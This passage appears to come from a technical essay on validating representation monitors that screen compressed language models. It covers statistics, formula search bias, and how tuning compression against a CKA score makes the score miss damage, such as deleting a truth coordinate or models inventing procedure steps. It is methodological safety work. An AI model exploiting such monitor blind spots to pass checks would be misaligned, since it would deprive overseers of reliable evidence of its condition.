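If 5% of variants fail, finding 59 failures requires fully testing about 1,180 variants, which would take about 180 GPU-hours at the speed of Lin and Sun's GSM8K run. Over-compressing models on purpose would produce failures faster, but those failures would be the easiest to catch. The miss rate would then apply to severely damaged models instead of the borderline ones a developer might ship by mistake.

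The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent, but failures from variants of one model are not. Suppose a developer collects 60 failures, ten from each of six base models, and outcomes within a model have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual correction, these are equivalent to about $60/(1+9\times0.5)$, or 11, independent failures. Even if the monitor caught all 60, its miss rate could still be as high as 24%.

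Published sensitivities are often based on few failures. Shesha's sensitivity of 90.2% suggests that it detected 37 of 41 damaged cases. If so, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 23%, even if all 41 cases were independent.

### Choosing the best of many formulas

If researchers try enough formulas, one will probably look good even if none of them works. If each of 42 useless formulas has an independent 5% chance of passing a test, there is an 88% chance that at least one will pass.

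Xu searched for a formula to predict compression damage using 42 templates and a genetic search. Xu also used three versions of the accuracy target and compared four ways of combining the stable ranks of different matrices, keeping the one with the strongest correlations. Leave-one-out testing doesn't correct for these choices, because the formula was chosen for its predictions across all the results, so every result influenced the choice. A sounder method is to choose a formula using some model families and test only that formula on another family.

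Andrew Zhang measured the effect of such a choice directly, using ten pruning masks (lists of which weights to remove). The mask that did best on a first sample of text was 4.87% better than its reference on that sample but 2.76% worse on new text.

A developer who tests several monitors on the same failures can make the standard stricter. With ten candidates, the Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by ten, and the number of failures each monitor must catch without a miss rises from 59 to 104.

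Preregistration means recording the predictions and the pass marks before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards. Wang and Bagci's accuracy forecasts narrowly missed their registered target. Without that target, the forecasts would have looked like a success, because their error was little more than half the error from assuming that every task declines equally. Registration for a compression monitor should cover the formula, the layer, the reference texts and the threshold. It should also define failure, for example as a drop of three points on a named test, because a researcher who can change that definition afterwards can reclassify misses as correct decisions.

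### When compression is tuned to the monitor

Passing all these tests doesn't guarantee that a monitor will keep working once developers use it to design the compression. The earlier example of true and false statements shows why. Each hidden state has a large coordinate for the subject and a small one for the truth value. Suppose a compression tool has to choose between two settings, and picks the one with the lower CKA drift:

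| Setting | CKA drift | Truth value read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Adds noise of variance 1 to both coordinates | 0.063 | 84% |
| Deletes the truth coordinate | 0.002 | 50% |

The tool picks the setting that destroys the truth value. Before the tuning, low drift may have been a fair sign that the model still worked, if ordinary rounding rarely deletes one coordinate and spares the rest. After the tuning, low drift is no longer a fair sign, because the search favours damage that the score gives little weight.

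When Lin and Sun fine-tuned Llama on TruthfulQA, greater similarity to the original hidden states went with a smaller change in loss on three of five benchmarks, but with a larger change on ARC and MMLU. On ARC, their regularizer preserved more similarity than mixing in reference texts did (0.932 against 0.918), but the loss changed more (0.020 against 0.011).

Even a highly repeatable score can mislead when it is used to choose which weights to prune. In another of Andrew Zhang's experiments, a score based on how the loss curves as weights shrink was consistent across separate halves of the data, with a reliability of 0.906. It predicted that the masks it favoured would beat two controls by about 16%, but the finished models were 6.0% and 7.7% worse than the controls. Repeating the measurement would not have revealed the problem, because the score measured the effect of small changes near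 the original model and the pruned models were far from it.

### Compressed agents that invent steps

Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, tested models compressed using a CKA score. Their software feeds random inputs to each weight matrix and compares the outputs before and after compression. It then divides the size budget among the matrices to keep the outputs similar.

They checked the variants in three conventional ways: whether perplexity stayed within 1.15 times the original's, whether MMLU accuracy held up, and whether internal outputs stayed similar. They also gave each model two written procedures, each with ten ordered steps plus a conditional step, and asked it to list the exact steps of one. A step counted as invented if it came from the test's stock of steps but was not in that procedure. The table shows how many more invented steps per query the variants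 produced than the original.

| Model | Compression | Perplexity relative to original | Extra invented steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | SVD | 1.07 | 1.73 |
| Mistral-7B | Pruning | 1.18 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-8B | SVD | 1.17 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | Pruning | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mild SVD | 1.09 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Stronger SVD | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pruning | 1.29 | 0.07 |

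In all three models, low-rank compression caused more invention than pruning with a similar or larger rise in perplexity. A monitor validated only on pruned variants could therefore fail on low-rank ones. The evidence that the perplexity check misses bad variants is narrower and comes mainly from Mistral. Kennedy and Kennedy count the Qwen variant as passing, but 1.17 is above their limit of 1.15. On Llama, the check would have rejected the variant that invented steps.

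The models listed the steps but did not carry them out, so this tests how well they follow instructions more than how well they act as agents. Steps taken from the other procedure in the prompt also counted as invented, so some of the apparent invention may have been copying.

The result most relevant to tuning comes from another Qwen variant, for which the software had divided the size budget using the CKA score. This variant had a lower loss than one with a random division, but it still invented 0.64 more steps per query than the original. The tuning did not prevent these extra steps, and it is unclear whether it caused them, because Kennedy and Kennedy do not report how many steps the randomly divided variant invented.

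The researchers propose their own screen, which uses only the weights. It flags a variant if the sum of squared compression errors is more than 1% of the sum of squared original weights, and more than 0.7% of that error lies in its eight strongest directions. The screen classified all six labelled Mistral and Llama variants correctly, but the researchers had set the thresholds using those same six. Only three of the six were failures, and catching all three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. The researchers call the thresholds illustrative and suggest testing the screen's predictions on new variants.

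A developer who tunes compression to a monitor should therefore validate the monitor again on the tuned variants and keep at least one behavioural test out of the tuning.

### From advice to limited reliance

No deployer, evaluator or standards body appears to use or require a representation monitor for compressed models, though there are proposals to do so. *Silent Alarm* (2026), for example, describes a one-pass measure of whether a model internally recognizes dangerous requests, and recommends using it to screen quantized models before behavioural tests.

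The closest official rule concerns models' behaviour. Companies that sign the EU's code for general-purpose AI must normally have outside evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can claim an exemption for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, and similar safety depends partly on comparable benchmark performance.

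Without an established standard, a developer could come to rely on a monitor in stages. In advisory use, the monitor decides only which variants to test first, and every variant gets a full test before release. A false alarm then delays a variant's test, and a miss wastes some testing. The absence of a warning should not count in a variant's favour. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) sets the same limit on its own screen, which can identify models that need safety testing but can't certify the rest as safe. In some of the quantized models it covers, quality scores held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell sharply.

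A developer could collect the 59 failures through shadow use, which means registering a threshold, running the monitor on every variant and recording the decision it would have led to, while still using full tests to make the real decisions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends building such tests around the tasks the model will be used for, comparing each variant with its exact original under identical settings, and repeating small or noisy evaluations. If a developer makes twenty variants of each model and 5% fail, collecting 59 failures would take about 59 models, so most developers would have to pool their results with others.

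If a monitor passes, the developer could start relying on it in a limited way, skipping the full test for some unflagged variants. These should be of the kind covered in shadow use. Sharing a label such as INT4 does not make two variants the same kind, because 4-bit variants can differ in group size, calibration data, unrounded layers and the software that runs them. *Inference for Reasoning Models* would restrict approval to the model, tools, hardware and tasks measured. Andrew Zhang also advises keeping the uncompressed model available so the developer can go back to it.

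*Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) relies on a quantized model for a case only if the margin between the model's possible decisions exceeds a certified threshold, and uses the 16-bit original for the rest. The paper uses 250 decisions to pick candidate thresholds and a separate 996, each from a different patient, to bound how often the two models disagree. The guarantee covers only agreement with the original, which can itself be wrong.

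Random audits would show whether the monitor still works. With the illustrative error rates above and 5% of variants failing, the monitor leaves about 91% of variants unflagged. If the developer fully tests every flagged variant and a random tenth of the others, they still skip the full test for about 82% of variants. The developer must choose the audited variants at random, because picking suspicious ones would distort the estimate of the miss rate.

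Audits find problems slowly, however. If an update to the quantizer made the monitor miss every failure, an average of nine broken variants would ship before an audit of 10% of unflagged variants caught one. Auditing half of the unflagged variants would reduce that average to one, but the developer would then skip only about 45% of full tests. The developer should therefore return the monitor to shadow use after any known change to the quantizer, the software or the intended tasks, rather than wait for an audit to find a failure.
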